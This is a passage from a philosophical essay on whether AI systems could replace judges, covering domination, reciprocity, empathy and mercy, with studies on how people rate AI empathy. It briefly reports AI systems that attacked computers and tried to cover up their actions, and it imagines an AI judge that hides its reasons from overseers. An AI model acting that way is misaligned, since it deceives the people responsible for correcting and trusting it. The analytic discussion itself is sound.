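Pettit argues that this is not domination as long as citizens have equal influence over the law, the law rests on reasons that everyone can accept, people can contest decisions and have abuses punished, and local standards justify trust in the officials. If a decision then goes against someone, he considers it just "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram answer with the example of police who may search anyone on reasonable suspicion. They suspect that even when all these conditions hold, people who have been searched will still feel that they were at the officer's mercy.

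Automation seems to solve the problem. A machine has no will, so by Pettit's definition it cannot dominate anyone. It follows rules without discretion and has no moods or wish for deference. Sparks and Jayaram think automation also serves social equality, because nobody is the social inferior of a machine. They compare the machine to old laws, whose makers are dead and so cannot be anyone's superiors.

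An obvious objection is that machines are tools that transmit the will of whoever designs or installs them. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even an unfair rule is less dominating if someone fixes it in advance, because people then know what to expect and need not seek anyone's favour. They admit that this is not enough, since a bank's lending program can simply carry out the bank's wishes. Laws carry the same danger, but avoid it when elected representatives make them, people can challenge them, and they rest on acceptable reasons. An automated system that met those conditions would be a tool of the public. Allowing appeals to a human would bring back some discretion, but less than there was before automation.

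*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) uses Pettit's ideas to argue against automation, on the ground that delegating decisions to AI could not guarantee citizens an equal share in controlling the state. But the paper is about replacing votes, which would take from voters a direct share of power that a tenant in a rent court doesn't have. The danger to the tenant is that rules set in advance protect her only until someone changes them, and anyone free to rewrite the model's instructions would have the slave master's power over her.

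Some of Pettit's followers also deny that domination needs a dominator. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower both men and women, but the law would punish him for attacking a man and would not reliably punish him for attacking a woman. On Gädeke's view, only the women are dominated, because of their lower standing, and they would be dominated even if the mugger stayed at home. Replacing a human judge with an AI that has no will would not end that kind of domination.

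Sparks and Jayaram respond that automation can also help with standing. Human officials may twist the rules in bad faith or draw distinctions that no public reason supports, whereas a machine has no ends of its own and its designers can restrict the factors it considers. This is true, but standing also depends on who has to appear before the machine. Suppose that tenants and benefit claimants got an AI judge while companies and homeowners kept human ones. Even if the AI treated every tenant impeccably, the arrangement would still imply that tenants' cases did not merit a person's time. If the AI was known to be better, however, the homeowners might complain instead.

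### Systems that act as agents

In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for very advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", a prospect they considered remote in 2022. The systems they use as examples are simpler ones, red-light cameras and programs that compare an application with a standard. Their argument suits the English algorithm that sets instalments for people who admit a debt well, because it is a system of this kind.

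It suits a language model less well. When a model decides whether the tenant acted reasonably, no rule dictates the answer, so the model has discretion. Its decisions can also vary from one run to the next, as GPT-4o's did in the war-crimes appeal. Random variation is not domination, since chance has no will. But a model might also respond to deference. If tenants discovered that flattering submissions won more often, they would ingratiate themselves with the court just as they would with a vain judge. A court could test a model for this fault before using it.

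It is also less obvious than it was in 2022 that AI systems have no ends of their own. Susienka, who doubts that they can be moral agents, accepts that many pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. Lindsey goes further, describing systems that attacked real computers and tried to cover up their actions. Pettit's definition does not mention consciousness, so an AI judge that favoured certain results and hid its reasons from its overseers would come close to meeting it. Philosophers could dispute whether the system really intended anything, but the tenant would have the same reason as before to study its preferences and avoid offending it.

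So the argument that a machine cannot dominate fails for the systems most likely to replace a judge. These systems need not dominate, however. Pettit's remedy for domination is to control power, and appeals, published instructions and outside tests can control an AI's power as they do a human's. The argument's failure means only that an AI must meet the same conditions as a human judge.

Sparks and Jayaram are uneasy about a machine that sends people to prison, even justly. They trace this to another kind of role reversal, in which the person before the court judges the judge. A tenant can blame or resent a human judge and expect her to recognise it, but in a caste system people at the bottom are not supposed to reproach those at the top. Sparks and Jayaram think that people can criticise an automated system but cannot sensibly blame it, since it has no will that could be good or bad. They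 are not sure how much this matters, and observe that society "isn't like a marriage".

Their defence of automation and their unease about it both depend on the machine's lack of a will. The tenant could sensibly resent an AI judge that had a will, but it could also dominate her. If it had none, she would be safe from its whims but have nobody to reproach. No improvement in the technology would give her both advantages. A human judge gives her somebody to reproach but exposes her somewhat to that person's will, and many people would accept this if the controls on the judge were good.

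### Whether the relation requires a human

Suppose the visitor from another planet landed this morning, is subject to no human law, and leaves tonight. Role-reversibility rules it out as a judge. Suppose instead that it has lived in the tenant's city for thirty years, votes, rents a flat, and would lose the flat if it stopped paying. It lives under the same law as the tenant and could come before the same court, so role-reversibility gives no reason to exclude it.

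Tasioulas's account of reciprocity leads to the same result more easily. He describes the general relation as one between human beings, but it depends on their capacity to act on reasons, which the visitor shares. He also says that a common human nature helps people to interpret one another. That is a good reason to prefer human judges to a visitor who keeps misunderstanding people, but it no longer applies once the visitor understands them as well as human judges do. The visitor with the flat could have the political relation too, and a defendant could owe it an account as a fellow citizen.

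Susienka comes closest to an objection that the visitor could not meet. The argument relies on "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are owed simply as moral agents. Someone facing life in prison deserves a judge who appreciates what the decision will mean for their life. Sending everyone to an AI would treat them alike, but that would not be enough, because none of them would have a judge who recognised them as an equal and shared their vulnerability.

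Most of this concerns capacities that Susienka thinks AI lacks. But Susienka also asks whether, even if an AI could bear the moral weight of a decision, people should hand the task to an agent "who lacks the relational obligations that we bear to one another". The equal-capacity test doesn't settle this question, because the answer depends on where the obligations come from. Susienka traces a judge's special duties to the role of judge, which the visitor could take on. If the more basic obligations come from living together under common rules, the visitor should have acquired them after thirty years in the city. They would exclude the visitor only if they came from belonging to the human species, and Susienka gives no argument for that. Susienka would also let people have an AI judge if they wanted one, for instance because human judges had treated people like them unfairly.

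The relation therefore seems to require a judge who lives under the law and has something to lose by it. The judge need not be human or, as the foreign judges show, strictly a fellow citizen. An AI would find this condition much harder to meet than the visitor would. Copies of a single model might hear ten thousand cases at once. If a court switched off the copy that had wronged the tenant, the others would carry on unaffected, and the copy itself would lose nothing if it had no wish to continue. Before the tenant could say that an AI judge lived under the same law as she did, the judge would have to be one identifiable individual that cared about its future, and lawmakers would have to let the courts take that future away.

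## Whether judging requires empathy, and whether an AI can have it

A judge could live under the same law as the tenant, and have as much to lose by it, without understanding what the tenant is going through. People who say that a machine lacks the empathy to judge often mean roughly that it lacks this understanding. G'sell (2021), in *AI Judges*, mentions that Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot Eliza, argued in 1976 that important decisions should not be left to machines because they lack compassion and wisdom.

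It is hard to assess the complaint without knowing what empathy is, and psychologists use the word for several different things. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis remarks in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Researchers who study AI mostly distinguish three parts, which Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, define roughly as follows:

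- Cognitive empathy is recognising accurately what another person thinks or feels. The judge realises that the tenant is giving short answers because she is frightened, not because she is hiding something.
- Affective empathy, which Festor and colleagues call emotional empathy, is sharing the feeling. The judge feels some of the tenant's dread.
- Motivational empathy, or concern, is caring how things go for the other person and being inclined to help.

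A person can have one of these without the others. A con man may understand a widow's loneliness and feel no concern for her. A toddler who cries because another child is crying shares the distress but doesn't understand it. Someone who donates to prevent malaria may be deeply concerned about the people at risk without ever having tried to imagine what the disease feels like.

### What each part would add to a judgment

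Judges need cognitive empathy because they must often decide what people thought and felt. The tenant's case may depend on whether she honestly believed that the landlord had agreed to the whole deduction. In other cases a judge must decide whether a threat frightened a man into signing a contract, or why a woman went back to a husband who hit her. A judge who reads people badly will get these questions wrong. Cognitive empathy is therefore valuable mostly because it makes decisions more accurate, and the equal-accuracy test already assumes that the machine is as accurate as a human judge. The rest of its value lies in how the judge treats people. For example, only a judge who has understood the tenant's worry can write an explanation that addresses it.

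Concern makes a judge use that understanding. The fifteenth eviction of the day looks much like the other fourteen, and a judge who does not care what happens to the tenant may not bother to scroll back through the text messages. But a judge has to care about everyone the decision affects. The landlord may need the rent to pay his mortgage, and other tenants may find it harder to rent a flat if courts make agreements unreliable.

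What affective empathy adds is less obvious. Sharing the tenant's dread might help a judge notice something she would have missed, or take more care, but something else could have the same effect. Affective empathy has a process value of its own only if the tenant is owed a judge who feels something.

### Responsive judging

Sourdin and Cornes (2018), in *Do Judges Need to Be Human?*, argue that a good judge is "responsive", which requires intuition, empathy and compassion as well as conscious legal reasoning. As Ebrahimi Afrouzi summarises it, they object to AI judges because judges without empathy could not respond as well to the emotions underlying a case. Suppose two sisters go to court over their mother's clock, which is worth forty pounds. A judge who sees only a question of ownership will decide it correctly but leave the sisters enemies. A judge who realises that they are really arguing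 about who looked after their mother may end the quarrel by saying so.

This is a good argument for cognitive empathy and some concern, but it doesn't show that the judge must share the sisters' grief. It is also hard to reconcile with Sourdin and Cornes's forecast a year later, in *Must a Judge be Human?* (2019), that full automation was more likely at the lower levels of judging. People lose their homes in lower courts, whereas lawyers in a supreme court mostly argue about points of law. If the problem with machines is that they lack responsiveness to emotion, they would do less harm in a supreme court.

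Judges describe something similar to responsiveness. Smith's *No judicial drones*, in the Irish magazine *Village*, reports on a 2025 study based on interviews with twelve British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. One said that a judge must sometimes see that logic is leading the wrong way and that "you need a practical, humane result". Several thought that in some kinds of case a human judge gives people emotional closure and a sense of dignity. Another comment was that nobody should underestimate "the catharsis that there is in a trial", which lets the losing party say that they understand why they lost.

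Smith uses the word "empathy" to sum up these views, but none of the judges he quotes does, and their remarks concern several different things. Recognising that a result would be inhumane takes moral judgment, which feeling may or may not assist. The catharsis depends on the loser understanding the decision, and not directly on what the judge feels. Another remark, that "we want a decision, as a matter of principle, made by a human being", is not about empathy. The judges were also less concerned about small cases. One could imagine a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but not for sending someone to prison or taking their children away. If judging always required empathy, the car dispute would require it too. The judges seem to think that empathy matters more when a person has more to lose.

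### The case against sharing feelings

In 2007, as a presidential candidate, Barack Obama promised to choose judges with the empathy to recognise what it is like to be a teenage mother, poor or old. Glynn and Sen (2015), in *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, quote a critic who replied that a judge should have "empathy for no one" and simply follow the law.

The psychologist Paul Bloom made a more careful case in his book *Against Empathy* (2016). He argues against affective empathy, which means feeling what you think another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight, which shows one person brightly and leaves everyone else in the dark. People feel it more readily for those who are attractive, nearby or like themselves, and nobody can feel a thousand people's pain a thousand times as strongly as one person's. Bloom discusses an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a seriously ill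 girl on a waiting list for treatment. People who were told to imagine how the girl felt were much more willing to move her ahead of other children, including ones who needed the treatment more or had waited longer.

A courtroom resembles that experiment because the judge sees the tenant but not the people who would find it harder to rent a flat if the tenant won. Even between the two parties, a judge who was once evicted will probably feel more for the tenant, and one who lets out a flat will probably feel more for the landlord. The effect of the defendant's likeability on the judges in the war-crimes appeal may be an example of this selective empathy, though nobody measured what those judges felt.

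A defender of empathy could reply that the judge should feel for both sides. That would be an improvement, but the judge would still feel more for some people than for others, even after trying equally hard to imagine their situations. Bloom's alternative is compassion, by which he means caring about people without taking on their pain. He regards cognitive empathy as a tool that kind and cruel people can both use. His argument therefore applies to only one of the three parts, and he would prefer a judge who understands the tenant and cares what happens to her.

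### Judges with daughters

Glynn and Sen tested whether personal relationships affect how judges vote by comparing judges who had the same number of children but differed in whether they had daughters. Parents do not usually choose the sex of a child, so it is more or less chance which of these judges have daughters, and a difference in how they vote is probably due to the daughters. Comparing judges with and without feminist friends would not test this, because people choose their friends.

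Glynn and Sen examined how 224 US federal appeals court judges voted in 990 cases about women's rights between 1996 and 2002. Most of the cases concerned discrimination at work. Judges with at least one daughter voted wholly or partly for the woman's side about 7 percentage points more often than judges with only sons. That difference is a little under half the gap between judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents. Having more than one daughter did not increase the effect. In a sample of about 3,000 cases on all subjects, having a daughter made no clear difference.

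Glynn and Sen call this evidence that empathy may affect decisions, but they did not measure empathy. Protectiveness does not fit their results, because fathers protecting their daughters should also have been harsher in criminal cases, and they were not. Lobbying by daughters does not fit either, because two daughters should then have had more influence than one, and they did not. Two explanations remain. Fathers may learn from their daughters about problems they had never met, such as pregnancy discrimination, or they may now have something to gain from fairer workplaces. Glynn and Sen lean towards learning, because the effect appeared mainly among men, who had more to learn, but that comparison included only 26 women, too few to confirm this explanation.

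The effect may reflect insight that fathers gain from having daughters, or bias towards the side their daughters might one day be on. Vote totals cannot distinguish the two, because nobody knows which of the women ought to have won. Insight should help a judge separate strong claims from weak ones, so it would make a father vote more often only for women with strong claims, while bias would make him vote more often for women with either. Researchers could test for this difference by giving judges invented cases of known strength.

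The study also has no neutral baseline. Glynn and Sen separately examined the 46 judges who had one child or none. Their figures imply that judges whose only child was a daughter voted for the woman's side about 44% of the time, compared with about 27% for those whose only child was a son. Judges without children did so about 39% of the time, closer to the judges with daughters. Perhaps having a son makes judges less receptive to these claims. The numbers are tiny and childless judges differ in other ways, but it would be rash to assume that having daughters explains the difference.

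Whichever explanation is right, the study gives little support to the idea that judges must share people's feelings. Learning how employers treat pregnant women is cognitive empathy, or simply knowledge, and a machine does not need a daughter to acquire it. But the judges with sons had read the same kinds of brief and heard the same kinds of argument, and apparently that was not enough to teach them this, which is a difficulty for this view. Loving a daughter may have made the problem vivid to other judges in a way that evidence did not, so feeling may be how some people come to understand. Relying on feeling makes courts unreliable, however, because a woman's chance of winning then depends partly on the sex of her judge's children.

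### How well AI understands feelings

Psychologists test cognitive empathy by describing a situation and asking what the person in it probably feels, or what would help. In 2025 Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five standard tests of emotional intelligence to six language models. The models chose the designated answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when they were being developed. These results suggest that current systems do not entirely lack cognitive empathy. But the tests used short, simple scenarios with an answer key, and they do not show how well a model would read a tenant in court who may be hiding what she feels or be unsure of it herself.

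*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a human and one from GPT-4, and rated how compassionate the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third experiment, where the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the volunteers 3.47. Participants judged GPT-4's reply the better one 74% of the time when they did not know who had written each reply, and 62% of the time when they were told.

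The comparison was somewhat unfair to the volunteers, because they normally help callers by telephone and there were only five of them. In another comparison, raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of ordinary people whom the researchers had picked for writing well. But GPT-4 is now an old model, so its successors may do better.

Festor and colleagues separated the three parts. They took 100 pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble, half by people and half by GPT-4, and chose the ones that earlier readers had thought most human. They then told readers, sometimes falsely, who the author was. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the average ratings out of 5 included these:

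| Part of empathy | Human text, labelled human | Human text, labelled AI | GPT-4 text, labelled human | GPT-4 text, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Affective | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Concern | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

GPT-4's texts scored higher for understanding and concern whatever the label. For shared feeling, neither the author nor the label made a reliable difference. Because 288 of the original 931 readers could not recall the label, Festor and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 people and made the label harder to miss. The results for understanding and concern were the same, but readers now saw less shared feeling in texts labelled as AI (3.08) than in texts labelled as human (3.41).

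### Why a high rating doesn't show that anybody feels anything

We can't tell from these ratings whether GPT-4 felt anything. The readers saw only words, and the enormous amount of human writing it was trained on will have included many examples of people comforting one another. Mark Thornton, a psychologist whose work the Association for Psychological Science describes, compares the result to a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, where the average guess is better than most individual ones because the errors cancel out. He thinks people are receiving "a synthesis of human empathy", with the clumsy parts averaged away.

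Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, provide the best evidence that ratings depend on more than the words. In nine studies with 6,282 people, participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI. Those who believed a person had written it rated it as more empathic and supportive than those who believed an AI had. The difference in the first study was modest, about a third of a standard deviation. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated that study with a newer model and 272 people and found a somewhat larger difference, nearly half a standard deviation.

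According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, whether a reply was labeled as human or AI hardly mattered when it mainly expressed understanding, but did matter when it expressed shared feeling or concern. Some participants even chose to wait for a human who would read their story but not reply, which suggests that people want more than well-chosen words.

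Readers in the "human" group gave credit for shared feeling to a person who did not exist. So a rating, high or low, cannot prove whether the writer felt anything. Festor and colleagues overlook this when they say their results support the view that machines fail at emotional empathy because they have no emotions. In their experiments, the human texts scored no higher on shared feeling than GPT-4's, so the same reasoning would imply that the people who wrote them had no emotions either.

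The experiments also gave different results on how much the label matters. Festor's readers were judging advice to somebody else, while Rubin's participants had just described their own troubles, so they may have cared more about who was listening. *The AI empathy paradox* reports four more studies, by Joshua Wenger and colleagues, in which people chose to receive an empathic reply from a human rather than an AI 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. The tenant is in the position of Rubin's participants because the case is about her, and an honest court would have to tell her that the judge was an AI. Even if people found an AI judge's letters kind, they might not accept it as a judge.

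A judge's task also differs from anything in these experiments. A good reply to a friend usually takes the friend's side, but a judge has to decide between the tenant and the landlord. Telling both that they were right to be upset would not settle the case, so the sycophancy that can make a chatbot comforting would be worse in a court than coldness.

### The argument that no machine could have empathy

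Some philosophers think that no amount of progress will help. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, write about medicine and nursing, but their argument applies to judges if it works at all. It runs roughly like this:

1. In some kinds of care, people need someone who is moved by what happens to them, and recognising their emotions is not enough.
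2. A machine can recognise emotions but cannot have any, because emotions have their roots in the life of a biological creature.
3. A machine that expresses emotion is therefore simulating it, as a strategy for producing some effect.
4. Better technology can improve the simulation but cannot turn it into the real thing.

*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) explains the first step. On this view, a patient in therapy or with a long illness must sense that the carer respects her and wants to help because her well-being matters in itself. The second and third steps appear in a later essay, excerpted in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*. That essay says emotional intelligence resists mechanisation partly because of "the biological roots of emotions".

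*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, including Bloom, replies that people can benefit from feeling heard even when they know a program is producing the words, much as they can be moved by a character on television. Human empathy is real but scarce. People tire of it, avoid strangers who need it, prefer their own group, and bend fair rules for those they feel for. When the authors tried ChatGPT, it did none of these things. They accept that hiding that the empathy comes from an AI would be manipulative, and that empathy without moral discernment could encourage people to behave badly.

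The reply does not refute the argument, and its authors say that they are sidestepping the question of whether AI can really have empathy. Inzlicht (2024) explains in *The Anti-Anti Approach* that the article was meant less to celebrate AI than to defend it against critics, chiefly the neuroscientist Anat Perry. The article's claim about impartiality is also weaker than it sounds, because it rests on the authors' own conversations with one chatbot. Patel and colleagues found that models' ideas of what is reasonable lean towards those of some social groups, which is a reason not to assume, without checking, that a model's sympathies are evenly spread.

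Still, the first step of the in-principle argument looks doubtful even in medicine. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* observes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so requiring machines to feel something would hold them to a higher standard than nurses. The step is even weaker for judges, because a judge, unlike a therapist, works for neither party and may have to make a decision that ruins one of them. A tenant who has just lost her home might find a plain explanation easier to bear than the judge's tears.

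The third step raises a fair worry about honesty. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* says that a machine's claim to share an emotion is untruthful, however eloquent. If so, an AI judge should not write that it feels for the tenant. It can instead write that she spent the rent on the boiler because the flat was freezing and she trusted the landlord's message. Whether that sentence is true does not depend on what its writer feels.

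### How open the question of AI experience is

Nobody can currently prove or refute the second step, that machines cannot have emotions, though many researchers in this field take it for granted. It follows from some theories of consciousness, which hold that feeling depends on a living body that has to keep itself alive. Other theories hold that feeling depends on how a system processes information, so a machine of the right design would feel. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked the AI systems of 2023 for features that leading theories of this second kind treat as signs of consciousness. They concluded that none of the systems was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one that was.

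The biological origin of our emotions does not settle whether an AI could have them. Aeroplanes fly without the muscle and feathers that birds use, and a machine might likewise feel without our biology. But a computer model of a stomach digests nothing, and feeling may be more like digestion than like flight. Philosophers have argued for decades about which comparison is right, and no experiment has decided it.

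Asking an AI whether it has feelings does not help much. ChatGPT told Inzlicht and colleagues that it could not share feelings as humans do, but developers train models in how to talk about themselves, so the denial is weak evidence. A claim to have feelings would be weak evidence too, because models learn from text full of people's descriptions of their feelings. The experiments on introspection do not help either, because a model might report an internal state correctly even if being in that state felt like nothing.

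Even a machine with feelings might not have the relevant ones. A model that felt something like satisfaction when it finished a task still might not be able to share a tenant's dread of losing her home, because it has never had a home. A judge who has always been wealthy may have trouble with this too, though she has at least been cold and frightened at some time.

### The part that a judge needs

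Suppose a human judge has never shared other people's feelings. When a witness weeps, she notices and works out why, but feels nothing herself. She has learned to ask about what she might be missing, she takes as much trouble over a rude litigant as over a charming one, and she minds getting a decision wrong. If a medical report revealed her condition, few people would want to remove her from the bench or reopen her cases. Now suppose a second judge shares everyone's feelings intensely but constantly misreads their causes, and a third understands people perfectly but does not care what happens to them. Most of us would want both removed.

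If that is right, judging requires understanding and concern, and affective empathy at most helps. Affective empathy is also the part of empathy that AI most plausibly lacks. The evidence on understanding favours current models, at least when someone has put the situation into words.

Concern is the difficult case because the word can mean two things. It may mean a warm feeling towards the person, and nobody knows whether a machine could have that. It may also mean a settled disposition to give her interests their proper weight, even when she is tiresome and nobody is checking. A judge needs the disposition, and a court could test an AI judge for it by submitting the same case in the words of an articulate tenant and of one who rambles, then checking whether the system searches the messages as thoroughly for both. Present models might well fail. Lindsey reports that training intended to give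 models good values often does not carry over to new situations, and a model can produce a kind tone on request without having the disposition. This is a serious objection to using them now, but it concerns how reliably they behave, and it would apply equally to a human judge who was considerate only to people she liked.

Some people will still want more than this. A mother whose children a court is about to take away may want the person who decides to be moved by it, even if the decision and the reasons would be the same. That wish is natural, and the experiments in which people waited for a human reader suggest that it is common. But no legal system gives her a right to a judge who is moved. She may get one who feels nothing, or one who has heard two hundred such cases and has had to stop being moved by them to keep doing the job.

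## Whether mercy can be automated

A judge who is no longer moved by anything can still be lenient, but many lawyers doubt that a machine could be. Tasioulas quotes Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, on the common picture of AI as "an infernal machine". People who see AI this way fear that an AI judge would apply a rule even when the result was unjust, and would ignore pleas for compassion. Such a judge would lack both equity and mercy, which are different things.

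In 1999 a judge in Texas sentenced Sharanda Jones, a 32-year-old mother with no earlier convictions, to life without parole for conspiring to distribute cocaine. In 2015 President Obama cut the sentence to the 16 years she had served, because the punishment for offenders like her "didn't fit the crime". The legal scholar Adam Perry, in *Mercy*, describes this as equity, meaning that Obama corrected the result of a general rule that was too harsh for her case.

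Suppose a burglar deserves four years in prison, and nothing about his crime or his life makes that sentence unjust. The judge sees the burglar's small son crying in the public gallery and, out of compassion, sentences the burglar to three years. He would have had no grounds to complain about four years, so the one-year reduction is mercy.

Equity is easier to automate than mercy. Simon (2026), in *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion*, accepts that robot judges might treat like cases alike, but does not think this would justify losing the equitable discretion of human trial judges. Tasioulas, though, points out that reason itself requires equity. When a rule goes wrong in a particular case, it does so for a reason, and a machine that could recognise that reason could act on it. GPT-5 applied the Kansas damages cap whenever the local rule led to it, so current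 models may be too reluctant to depart from rules. But that reluctance comes from how developers trained them, and developers could train them differently.

### The claim that mercy cannot be automated

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate". They trace role-reversibility, the idea that the judge could have been in the dock, through the history of thought about criminal justice, from the early Greek philosopher Anaximander to Aristotle and Seneca. They conclude that it facilitates mercy, because such a judge decides with what they had earlier called a "there but for the grace of god" dynamic.

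The last step does not follow from the others. If being open to judgment only helps people to be merciful, a machine might be merciful without it. Showing that a machine cannot be merciful requires a stronger premise, either that only someone exposed to the same fate can show mercy, or that mercy must be free in a way that no automated decision could be.

### Exposure to the same fate

The Roman Stoic Seneca wrote his treatise on mercy for his pupil, the emperor Nero. In it he remarks that few prosecutors would escape conviction under the law they cite, and that we have all done wrong. A judge who remembers this has a reason for gentleness that a machine could not share. But Seneca also suspects that nobody is slower to grant pardon than people who have often needed it, so he does not think that needing pardon reliably makes people merciful.

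Seneca did not think that only someone exposed to the same punishment could show mercy. The extracts in Merlin CCC's *Seneca on Clemency, or Mercy* (2023) include several definitions of mercy, one of which is "the leniency of a superior towards an inferior in fixing punishment". His model is an emperor whom no court would try, and he calls saving lives in crowds "a godlike use of power". If mercy required such exposure, neither Nero nor a god could have shown it.

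In *In Defense of Pardons*, Henderson (2025) defends presidential pardons as an important source of mercy in American criminal justice. He does so even though he wonders why, even in mercy, one member of the elite should override the will of the people, and concedes that the system is "woefully non-role-reversible". His position is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the exposure premise because it means that mercy can exist without role-reversibility.

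### Freedom from rules

The claim that mercy cannot be automated therefore needs the premise that mercy is free, meaning that it is leniency nothing settles in advance. If automating a decision means settling in advance what will produce it, then automated mercy is a contradiction. Brennan-Marquez relied on something like this premise in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the lecture contrasted justice, which concerns what people deserve, with mercy, which is undeserved and which legal rules cannot fully explain. However, this summary of the lecture concludes only that mercy will be "far harder to automate".

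When Seneca writes that mercy has "freedom in decision", he means freedom from the letter of the law, so the phrase supports this premise less than it seems to. Barrozo, a Harvard legal scholar, reads him as saying that mercy is unconditional, and thinks that ordinary punishment in Western countries falls short of such mercy. But Seneca's wise man has reasons for being merciful. He spares one offender because he is young enough to reform, another because wine led him astray, and an enemy because he fought out of loyalty. Seneca insists that the merciful decision is "the justest thing", and he thinks a wise man never grants pardon, which lets people off a punishment they ought to suffer. So Seneca's mercy is close to what we would call equity, and a machine could take an offender's age or drunkenness into account too.

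Aristotle gives no firmer support. He held that some wrongdoing deserves *sungnōmē* instead of blame. The philosopher Carissa Phillips-Garrett explains that the word covers sympathy, fellow-feeling, pardon and excuse. Fellow-feeling sounds like something only a human could have for another human, but Aristotle also describes *sungnōmē* as judging correctly what is equitable. He thought that equity corrects a law whose general wording doesn't fit the case, as the lawmaker would have done if present. In both accounts the lenient decision is the right answer to the case. Neither philosopher explains leniency that no reason required, such as the year taken off the burglar's sentence.

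Perry defines this freedom more exactly. To receive mercy, he argues, you must first be *at* someone's mercy, as a captive is at a pirate's, with nobody else able to effectively control what that person does to you. The person must intend to treat you harshly, then change their mind and spare you for the sake of sparing you. On this account, a judge's lenient sentence is not mercy, because the law specifies which factors judges must consider and which they must ignore, and an appeal court can correct them. An American president, by contrast, may grant or refuse a pardon for any reason or none.

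| What mercy might require | Human judge passing sentence | President granting a pardon | AI judge passing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the same punishment | Yes | In theory | No |
| Room to choose a lighter sentence | Within the legal range | Yes | Within the legal range, if the law allows it |
| Freedom from anyone's effective control | No | Yes | No |
| Overcoming an inclination to be harsh | Sometimes | Rarely | Unclear |

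Exposure is the only clear difference between the human judge and the AI, and mercy does not seem to require it. An AI whose operators could override or retrain it would fail Perry's test of freedom, but so would a judge whose rulings can be appealed.

Adding chance to a program would not give it the missing freedom. A program that shortened one prison sentence in ten at random would follow no rule about who should benefit, but the lucky offenders would not have received mercy. Perry imagines a duellist who is about to win when she remembers that she left the iron on at home, and runs off. Her opponent survives, but she has not shown mercy, because she did not leave in order to spare him.

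Someone might mean that human choices are free in the deeper sense that earlier causes do not determine them. Philosophers disagree about whether any choices are free in this sense, but no legal system makes a judge's power to reduce a sentence depend on the answer.

### Mercy that the law already contains

Tasioulas thinks that the law itself can provide for mercy and that people often wrongly assume it can't. For example, sentencing guidelines may treat an offender's repentance as a ground for leniency, and a court that follows them is applying a rule. Similarly, in many English eviction cases, a judge must normally order the tenant to leave within fourteen days but may allow up to six weeks if leaving sooner would cause exceptional hardship. An AI judge could apply either rule.

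*The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy* (2023) divides mercy into two kinds. "Justice" mercy adjusts a punishment to keep it proportionate, for instance when prison would make an offender suffer unusually badly. Programmers could write it into a deductive algorithm, which applies stated rules. "Pure" mercy departs from justice and is unpredictable, so it would mainly need an inductive algorithm, which learns from past decisions without needing stated rules.

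A defender of Henderson and Brennan-Marquez can reply that mercy stops being mercy once a rule guarantees it. If the guidelines take six months off a sentence for repentance, a repentant offender is entitled to that reduction, and the judge who grants it gives him only his due. On this view, the people who wrote the guidelines were merciful, and the court carries out their decision.

The point about the word is fair, but it makes the claim much less important. Much of what people want from a merciful court would then count as law or equity, which a machine could apply. Even Obama's commutations partly followed rules. The US Justice Department had published criteria for them, such as at least ten years served and good conduct in prison, and a program could have done much of the sorting. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's claim would then cover only leniency that no rule promises and no reason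 requires, such as the burglar's missing year.

### Whether a judge may be merciful at all

Immanuel Kant would have said that the burglar's judge had no right to take the year off the sentence. Tasioulas quotes Kant's description of equity as "a mute divinity that must not be heard". Kant thought that letting offenders off was the greatest injustice a sovereign could do, except where the crime was against the sovereign himself. Tasioulas disagrees, but notes that Hegel and Bentham were broadly as sceptical of mercy. Bentham wanted to replace harsh laws with better ones so that nobody would need a pardon.

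Kant's exception suggests that the right to be merciful belongs to the person wronged. Seneca similarly urges Nero to forgive wrongs done to himself much more readily than wrongs done to others, because it is not generous to give away what belongs to someone else.

In 2004, Majid Movahedi threw acid in the face of Ameneh Bahrami, who had refused to marry him, and blinded her. She asked the court in Tehran to have him blinded in return, and it agreed. In 2011, when he was already in the hospital to be blinded, she spared him, as Iranian law allowed her to. Perry uses her decision to argue that mercy does not require compassion, since the reasons she gave were about the worldwide attention the case had attracted. The case also shows why the victim's position is special, because a judge who spared Movahedi against her wishes would have been giving away something that belonged to her.

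The same applies to the tenant. Her landlord can show mercy by forgiving the rent she owes, but a judge who cancelled the debt out of pity would be giving away money owed to the landlord.

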